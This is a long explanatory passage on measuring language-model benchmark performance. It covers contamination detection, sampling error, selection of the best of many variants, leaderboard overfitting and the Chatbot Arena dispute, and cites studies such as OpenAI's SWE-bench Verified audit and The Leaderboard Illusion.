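Language models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Membership inference uses this to decide whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the text and counts the text as seen if the loss is below a threshold. A variant called Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, because unseen text should contain more tokens with very low probability. These methods need token probabilities, so, as *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out, they don't work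 on most models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

A text can also be probable because it is simple or famous. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference therefore can't prove that a commercial model trained on a given text. A proof needs a known false positive rate, which here is the chance that the test would flag a model trained on everything except that text. Measuring this rate would mean retraining the model without the text, probably many times. Outsiders don't have the data to do this, and it would be too expensive even for someone who did.

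One substitute researchers have tried is to test the model on texts published after its training ended, which it can't have seen. But newer texts mention newer events, so the detector may only be distinguishing old text from new. Another is to compare a published text with unpublished versions of it. Zhang, Das and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how this can fail. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included Leo Osborne, and a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to the same text about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The comparison would therefore wrongly suggest that the developer had trained on the books.

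This objection matters more in a copyright suit than in an evaluation. If a model was trained on a blog post that quotes a test answer, its score is suspect whether or not it was also trained on the original. But the objection still applies to a benchmark question that is merely about a well-known subject.

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The first uses a canary, a random string that a publisher chooses from N equally likely ones and adds to a text before releasing it. An auditor then ranks all N strings by the model's loss, from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the canary, the chance that it ranks among the top k is at most k/N, so a test that flags canaries in the top 1% has a false positive rate of at most 1%. This works only if the benchmark's creators added a canary before release. The second kind is verbatim recall. If a model reproduces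 a long and distinctive passage from a short prompt, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

### The order of the questions

In many existing benchmarks, the order of the items can serve as something like a canary. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) bases a test on this. A model that has never seen the benchmark file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders, but a model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

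The auditor joins the items into one long text in their published order and computes its probability under the model. The auditor then shuffles the items, computes the probability again, and repeats this m times. If k of the m shuffled versions are likelier than the published one, then

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose the published order is likelier than all of 99 random reorderings. Then k is 0, m is 99 and p = 1/100. For a clean model, each of the 100 orderings is equally likely to rank first, so the published order would rank first in about one test in 100. If four of the reorderings had been likelier, p would be 5/100. The p-value is the chance that a clean model gives a result at least this extreme, not the chance that the model is clean.

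The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the file's items was equally probable before anyone saw the file. A file violates this assumption if its items are sorted by topic, numbered or arranged with near-duplicates side by side, because a model that was not trained on the file may also assign that order a higher probability than others. Benchmark creators can satisfy the assumption by shuffling the items before they publish.

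Since p can't fall below 1/(m + 1), very strong evidence would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into blocks of consecutive items and shuffle within each block. For block i they compute

sᵢ = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

and use a t-test, a standard check on averages, to see whether the mean of the sᵢ is above zero. This version is cheaper but needs a further assumption, that the items are independent draws from one source.

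To measure what the test can detect, the team trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten small test sets. The block version detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower, but none of the three that appeared once. In a second experiment, it detected some sets that appeared only twice, and the threshold for detection was around four copies.

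Oren and colleagues then audited four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions. About 30 independent tests of clean models would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time, and the team treats the result as borderline.

The order test detects only copies of the benchmark file itself. SWE-bench's gold patches can enter training data from the histories of 12 separate projects, in no particular order, so a model could have memorized all of them without the test detecting it.

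### A twin of a mathematics test

An evaluator can also check for contamination without examining the training data, by testing whether a score holds up on new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers composed the problems for a twin set, GSM1k, without using language models. They worked from three GSM8K examples and a required number of solution steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any for which the two people's answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the team kept the 1,205 that best matched the size of GSM8K's answers.

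The new problems need to match the old ones in difficulty, because even an uncontaminated model would score lower on a harder set. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

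Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the twin set than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the twin at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no gap. Contamination seems to be only part of the explanation. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was a modest 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability, and one model family showed almost no gap even though its developers reported training it on a few GSM8K problems. The team suggests that some developers had collected training data similar to GSM8K, or had chosen among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. A twin set can detect the effects of all these practices but can't show which one caused a gap. A gap also doesn't mean that a model can't reason. Phi-2 lost 6% and still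 solved more than half of the new problems.

The small gaps of the leading models are harder to interpret now than they were in 2024. The GSM1k team thought that those models either reasoned well enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones, or came from developers who filtered their data better. It leaned towards the first explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and a developer was unlikely to filter the data for just one model. The MuSR experiment of Spiesberger and colleagues suggests a third explanation, because the gains spread to unseen stories and a twin set in the same style would probably have shown no gap. Twin sets can also become contaminated themselves. The team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, and later models may have trained on it.

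### Disguising the questions

It is cheaper to alter old questions than to write new ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug report, replaced the project's own names for files, classes and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program converted the model's commands back, so that the original tests still ran. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

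| Model | Original | New names only | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not run | 42.3% |

Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak, which may be why its score fell the most. Rewording the bug reports alone lowered scores by at most two points, so an auditor who did only that would have found almost no evidence of contamination. In one Django task, the model took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

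The disguise might make the tasks harder, since `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a set of database queries. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it. That is reassuring, but the numbers are small. The disguise reduced this model's successes on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter, which here would be only four or five tasks. Some of the drop on the older tasks may also come from losing ordinary familiarity with Django, which helps human programmers too and doesn't depend on leaked answers. A better control would use new bugs from the same 12 projects as SWE-bench Verified.

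Altered items can also miss contamination. In Singh's experiment, part of the benefit of a leak remained after the items were changed. Small samples add noise. When Reddy M and Karmakar reworded about 100 MMLU questions, GPT-4o's score rose by nine points, which memorisation can't explain.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified combined several kinds of evidence. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. In 82 of the tasks (59.4%), the tests or the description had flaws serious enough to make the task extremely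 difficult or impossible.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow: they required details that the description doesn't mention. One task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. The original fix for a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, dealt with three separate issues, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

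OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks are still 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every task except those would score about 84%, only three points above the record at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

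How strongly a success points to exposure depends on the ratio

P(pass | exposed) / P(pass | not exposed)

Exposed and unexposed models are both almost certain to pass an easy task, so a pass is no evidence either way. When a task requires a name it doesn't mention, an unexposed model has to guess the name, so its chance of passing is close to zero. If the chances were, say, 60% for an exposed model and 2% for an unexposed one, a single pass would multiply the odds of exposure by 30. The lower number is a judgment, though. A model that knows a project's naming habits may guess better than the reviewers assumed, so some of the 31 successes could have happened without exposure. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence because the model's reasoning shows that the name came from Django's release notes, which makes the leak derivative.

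OpenAI then tested for direct recall by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to elicit details from the other model. A judge model graded how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer, and OpenAI manually reviewed the examples it published.

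All three companies' models reproduced fixes or task text. Given a task number and a fragment of the description, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact condition that the fix added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task number for the username bug, gave details of the description and the patch, including `\Z`. Nobody could infer from the number that the task concerned usernames, although the patch is short enough for a good programmer to write unaided.

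Vaguer kinds of recall need a baseline. Chen and colleagues had human experts reveal each bug report to a model bit by bit and note any correct details the model added. For every model they tested, more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks showed signs of a leak, but that includes cases where the model named only an affected file or function. More than 18% involved patch or test content. *Cross-Context Verification* cites an earlier study in which models gave correct file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files from outside SWE-bench. Much of what looks like recall may therefore be good guessing, and only the excess over such a baseline is evidence of a leak.

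Even certain recall of some items doesn't reveal how much the total score is inflated. For a benchmark of n tasks, the inflation is

(1/n) Σ [P(pass task i, exposed) − P(pass task i, not exposed)]

where the sum runs over the exposed tasks. A model that can recite 100 of the 500 patches but would have solved 90 of those tasks anyway gains at most two points. If exposure accounted for all 31 of GPT-5.2's unlikely successes, they would be worth 6.2 points. OpenAI reports evidence that models are more likely to pass tasks they have seen, but it doesn't say by how much. Its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure is plausible, but the audit did not measure the effect.

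*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and excluding the flagged ones from the headline scores. This helps to the extent that the screening catches the tasks where memorisation affected the result.

### When further training hides the signs

Most detectors rely on a difference in how a model responds to questions it has and hasn't seen. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training can shrink that difference while much of the inflated score remains. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with answers written by a stronger model. They then measured how well ten detectors distinguished seen questions from unseen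 ones, using AUC, where guessing gives 50%.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.2% after fine-tuning on leaked questions, compared with 38.4% after clean fine-tuning. At that stage, the best detector, which compares the model with a reference model, had an AUC of 89%, and the simple loss test had 75%. Further training on clean questions with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, lowered these AUCs to 80% and 61%. After a longer run of 156 steps, which is short by industry standards, the loss test was close to guessing. The contaminated model still scored 45.6%, five points more than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning.

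Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a limit on how much an unusual output can influence the model in a single update. According to their analysis, correct answers to unseen questions vary more, so clipping affects them more. The updates then favor the model's typical correct answers, and its confidence on unseen questions rises toward its confidence on seen ones, which narrows the gap that detectors rely on. Experiments support this account, as GRPO cut the loss test's AUC by 14 points with clipping but only two points without it. Further supervised fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination.

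Contamination at the end of training was harder still to detect. The team took four models that had already learned to reason at length and fine-tuned them on leaked questions with worked reasoning. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but almost all the detectors did little better than guessing, and the best averaged around 60%. Fine-tuning had raised the models' confidence about equally on the leaked questions and on the unseen half of each benchmark.

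A negative result is stronger evidence that a model is clean when the test catches the relevant kind of contamination more often. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be contaminated or clean, and uses a test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the test catches 80% of contaminated models, a negative result lowers the probability of contamination from 50% to 17%. If it catches only 10%, the probability falls to 49%.

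Oren and colleagues calibrated the order test by planting test sets in a model's training data. For a model like theirs, a negative result is good evidence against ten copies of a benchmark file, but not against a single copy or a paraphrase. Many other checks have no such calibration. One common probe gives a model the beginning of a question and asks it to supply the rest, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) does with mathematics problems. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark, reports trying this on three leading models. They mostly did not attempt a faithful continuation, so the lack of recall is little evidence of what they had or hadn't seen. *SWE Atlas* reports that successful patches bore little resemblance to the human ones. This is evidence against verbatim copying, but a model can still use a remembered parameter name in a patch that is otherwise its own.

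Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release intermediate versions of their models, so that auditors can run these tests before reinforcement learning weakens the signs of contamination. Without these versions, a negative result from a probability-based detector on a finished reasoning model is very weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated.

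## Noise, and picking the best of many tries

A score can also rise without leaked answers or any improvement in the model. Any test has a limited number of items, so a model that happens to get a favourable set scores above its true level. This luck averages out over many tests, unless the researcher reports only the best result. Premise 2, that the difference is larger than chance or selection would produce, then fails.

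### Sampling error

Suppose a model has a true accuracy p, meaning that it would solve that share of all the tasks the same source could produce. Each item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a single score has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

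SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on a 500-item benchmark has a standard error of 1.8 points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the model could easily score 77% or 83%. If the benchmark has 30 items and the model's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is 9 points, and the model could easily score 35% or 65%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score, and warns that the usual formula understates this error when items are related. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard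 error nearly doubled. All SWE-bench tasks come from 12 projects, so its scores may also be less precise than the formula suggests.

Some of the noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Asking every question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the noise that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, four answers per question cut the total variance in half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behavior and can make the scores vary more from question to question.

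### Comparing two models

The coding team measured 60% with method X and 52% without it, on 500 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the team had tested the two models on different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 3.1 points, and the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 2 to 14 points.

But both models took the same test, and they probably found many of the same tasks easy or hard. Comparing them task by task removes this shared variation:

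SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ·SE_A·SE_B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the interval narrows to between 4 and 12. In that case X solved 83 tasks that the baseline missed and missed 43 that the baseline solved. On the other 374 tasks the two did equally well. Miller calls the extra precision "free", since it needs no further testing, only the results for each task.

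The same reasoning shows how many questions a test needs. Miller calculates that detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time takes about 1,000 questions, even if the models' answers involve no randomness. With 198 questions and one sampled answer to each, the smallest difference a researcher could detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points. Sampling ten answers to each question would lower it to 7.5 points.

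### The best of a hundred

Suppose that a laboratory tests 100 variants of a model on a 500-item test, and that each variant has a true accuracy of 80% and makes errors independently of the others. The average score will be close to 80%. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard errors above the mean, or 4.5 points on this test. A laboratory that reports its highest score can therefore expect to report about 84.5% for a model that is no better than the other 99.

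| Equally good variants tried | Expected excess, 500 items at 80% | Expected excess, 30 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 14 points |
| 20 | 3.3 points | 17 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 23 points |

If the coding team's method had no effect and the team reported the best of twenty versions trained with it, that version would score about 56% on average, so half of the eight-point lead would be luck. But the gain from luck grows slowly with the number of tries. Even picking the best of 10,000 versions would add only about seven points on the 500-item test.

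The expected excess is close to its largest when the variants' errors are independent. Variants of one model tend to solve the same items, so their scores rise and fall together. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). An excess of 4.5 points falls to 3.2 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.4 at 0.9. The invented laboratory's gain of three points from trying 200 prompts would fit a correlation of about 0.6, if its model's true accuracy was 80%.

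If the variants differ in quality, the winner is probably both better and luckier than average. A test on new items separates quality from luck, because only the difference in quality carries over.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

So far we have assumed that the variants were fixed before anyone saw a score. In practice, people look at a score, change something and test again, so each result influences the next model and the error can grow much faster.

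Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much faster with an attack on the kind of contest that Kaggle runs. Entrants submit an answer for every test item, but only some of the answers count towards the public score. When every answer is either 0 or 1, the attack works as follows:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Record the public score of each list.
3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
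4. For each item, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

A random list matches half of the n public answers on average. The lists that survive step 3 exceed half by about 0.4/√n on average. This advantage is negligible on any one item, but the majority vote combines it across hundreds of lists. With 4,000 public answers and 1,000 lists, a normal approximation gives a final public score of about 61%. The entrant never needs to look at the items, and the combined list would still get only half of any new items right.

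In general, the attack inflates the score by an amount that grows as √(k/n). For k models fixed in advance, the largest error grows only as √(log k / n). Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of them public. The public score climbed while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but to stop the attack, the rounding would have to be coarser than 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points in this contest.

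### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, gives entrants less information about their scores. It stores the best score it has displayed so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step η, the entrant sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again and learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

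Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the displayed score can improve at most about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. A short record is therefore enough to describe all the feedback an entrant receives, and there are only so many possible records of that length. Blum and Hardt bound the chance of a misleading score along each possible path through the contest and add up the bounds. They prove that, for a suitable η, the displayed score is very likely to stay within a constant multiple of

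(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true score of the best submission so far. The number of submissions k appears only inside the logarithm, so a persistent entrant gains little.

This guarantee is loose for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 answers and 1,000 submissions, the expression comes to 0.16, or 16 points, before multiplying by the constant. In the simulated attack the Ladder did much better, and its bias was no larger than the gain expected by chance from picking the best of k random lists. That experiment used a version that sets the step from the data. An improvement must exceed s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences from the previous best. This is a paired comparison, like Miller's. Blum and Hardt also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed.

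An entrant with several accounts can collect more feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Ten accounts would therefore require about ten times as much data as one.

### A reusable test set

The Ladder vouches only for the best score. A researcher may want to check many different findings against the same test set, or holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm for this called Thresholdout. The researcher can do anything with the training set but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm:

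1. The researcher asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a model.
2. Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training value. The researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with noise added, and deducts one from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

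The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Here it keeps each holdout item from having much influence on the answers, so the researcher can't fit a model to the quirks of particular items. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, every one of m answers is within τ of the truth while the budget lasts, provided that the holdout size n is at least of the order

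(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of questions m appears only inside logarithms, so it can be exponential in n, but the number of times the researcher overfits can grow only about as fast as n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitting as a drawback and proposes another method, for confirming hypotheses before publication.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst picked the variables that correlated best with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in the holdout too, and built a classifier from them. With 500 variables selected, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets.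 The holdout failed to reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used it to choose the variables. When the analyst accessed the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the method's tolerance of the true accuracy.

Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, considers the usual advice to fix the analysis in advance too restrictive for modern data analysis. But Thresholdout is restrictive too, because it needs a training set from the same source as the test, which many language-model benchmarks don't have. Both Thresholdout and the Ladder also need somebody to guard the answers, so neither can protect a benchmark like SWE-bench, which anyone can download and run as often as they like.

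### A new test set for ImageNet

In 2015 Hardt wrote that unreliable leaderboards were widely observed in competitions. By then researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for years, conditions that seemed ideal for adaptive overfitting.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. They drew candidates from Flickr, the original source, from a similar period, and paid workers to select the correctly labelled ones under nearly the original instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures. Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

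A drop like this can have three causes: overfitting to the old test set, sampling error, or new images that are harder. Sampling error is too small, at about one point either way for 10,000 images. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. They fitted a line to the ImageNet results:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because their designers had more past scores to learn from. The slope would then be below 1. It was 1.11 on ImageNet and 1.69 on CIFAR-10, so each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. The models also ranked in almost the same order on both tests. These results don't rule out overfitting that affects every model's score by about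 the same amount, which the team acknowledges would not show up in the slope.

Harder images seemed the more likely explanation. The team had recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. When the team built another test set from the images with the highest frequencies, average accuracy was two points higher than on the original benchmark. It was 11.8 points lower on the main test set, whose frequencies were meant to match the original's.

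Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the remaining unexplained drop in accuracy to selection bias introduced by this matching. About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Most Flickr candidates were poorer examples than ImageNet pictures, so a high measured frequency was often due to luck. They compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The coins look rigged, but another ten flips would show that they are not. When 40 workers judged each image, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one. After the team corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

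### Thousands of entries, little overfitting

Kaggle offers a cleaner experiment because it normally splits one pool of data at random into public and private parts, which makes them equally difficult. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests. They looked most closely at 34 that used plain accuracy and had at least 1,000 submissions each. In all but one, public and private accuracy stayed close across the full range of submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, it typically added less than a percentage point to public accuracy.

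Five contests had larger gaps, but each gap had another likely explanation. One contest had not split its data at random, and another had about 4,000 test items from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 items.

The evidence doesn't rule out small effects. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the real ones. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts, especially among the top submissions. Part of the excess may come from similar models making the same errors, which the calculation didn't account for.

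These contests were also hard to overfit by luck alone. The most popular one drew 35,247 submissions, but its public test set had 249,344 items, so the luckiest of 35,000 equally good entries would gain less than half a point. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

Several mechanisms could explain why reuse did so little damage. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who care only whether a model clearly beats the previous best are, in effect, running the Ladder by hand. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggest that similarity between models also helps, because testing many similar models gives fewer chances for a lucky result than testing as many unrelated ones. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both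 wrong on 85% of images, on average. If the models had made their errors independently, the figure would have been 62%.

Mania and colleagues also calculate that, by the standard bound, ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to measure the accuracy of 257,397 models, chosen in advance, with a 95% chance that every measurement is within one percentage point. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. They cite other work suggesting that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit, and they expect the full explanation to combine several of these effects.

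### Does this carry over to language models?

The models being compared are probably similar, at least within one laboratory, where many variants start from the same pretrained model. But the tests are often too small. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, a twentieth of the suggested minimum, and a single score on it has a standard error of about two percentage points. Some mathematics tests have only 30 problems.

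People also use the tests differently now. Kaggle hid the answers and limited how often entrants could submit, but a language-model developer can run a public benchmark thousands of times in private and publish one result. Outsiders then can't estimate how much of the score is luck. The two replications covered image classifiers and prediction contests, so their reassuring results are weak evidence about general-purpose language models on small public tests. Choosing model versions by their test scores may explain part of the score gaps between GSM8K and the test built to match it.

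### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena seemed to avoid these problems because it has no fixed questions. On this website, launched in 2023, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference in their ratings:

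P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings became the standard public ranking of language models.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased variants under false names, then publish the best and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. In the team's simulation, picking the best of ten variants raised the expected rating by about 100 points.

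Sampling error alone cannot produce a gain that large unless each variant gets very few votes. A rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, ignoring ties and any error in the opponents' ratings. The best of ten equally good variants would then gain about 10 points by luck, and the best of 27 about 13. Luck would add 100 points only if each variant had about 30 votes or fewer. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from variants that voters truly liked better.

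The operators made a similar objection in their April 2025 reply, saying that the simulation treated real differences between models as luck. They also disputed some of the paper's counts and said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. That rule stops a company from advertising a lucky score for a model nobody can use, but it doesn't remove the luck from the winner's score. New votes gradually reduce its effect. If the site keeps 3,000 private votes in the rating and adds 9,000 new ones, a 13-point excess shrinks to about 3 points.

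Earlier that month, Meta had announced Llama 4 Maverick with the Arena rating of an "experimental chat version", which had reached second place. The public could download only a different version, which came about thirty places lower when the site ranked it. The site's operators said that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected of developers, that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was customised to please voters, and that they would update their policies. The gap was too large for sampling error to explain. The experimental version really was better at winning votes, but the rating Meta announced was for a model that users could not get.

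Singh and colleagues raise two further complaints that don't depend on the simulation. The first is unequal access to data. By their estimate, Google's and OpenAI's models took part in 19.2% and 20.4% of all battles, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Each battle gives a developer a real user's prompt and a verdict. In an experiment, the team increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same practice effect on exam questions, and companies with more Arena data can benefit from it more. The experiment doesn't show how any company used its share of the data.

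The other complaint is that the site had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of those 205, 64% had open weights or fully open code. The rating formula uses common opponents to compare models that have never been matched directly, so removing many models can make the remaining ratings less reliable.

Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose that the study began when a Cohere model seemed to get too few battles. They asked the operators about this in November 2024. The next month the operators published a policy promising consistent sampling, but the team reports that it still saw disparities. Cohere also entered private variants of its own to measure how much they helped.

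The team asked the site to remove models evenly across licence types, list every removal, and assign battles where they would reduce uncertainty most. To limit selection, it proposed a public cap on private variants, such as three per company at a time, and permanently publishing every variant's score. Publishing every score would help even if companies kept testing dozens of variants, because anyone could then count the tries and estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck.

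## Metrics that do not measure what the claim says

The experimental Llama 4 reached its high rank on Chatbot Arena without leaked answers or luck. But taking the rank as a sign of better reasoning meant assuming that voters reward good reasoning more than, say, a friendly tone. This is premise 3, that the metric tracks the ability the claim names. The premise can also fail on tests with fixed questions and exact answers.

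### Ten tokens, all or nothing

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long and is scored by exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Score, 10-token answers | Score, 30-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
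| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

Suppose a test marks an answer correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct, and errors are independent. Improving per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% raises the test score from about 0.1% to 11%, while improving it from 80% to 95% raises the score to 60%. Someone who sees only the test scores would conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

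This calculation is central to a dispute about larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In its examples, such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities develop this way, tests on current models give little warning of what future models will be able to do.

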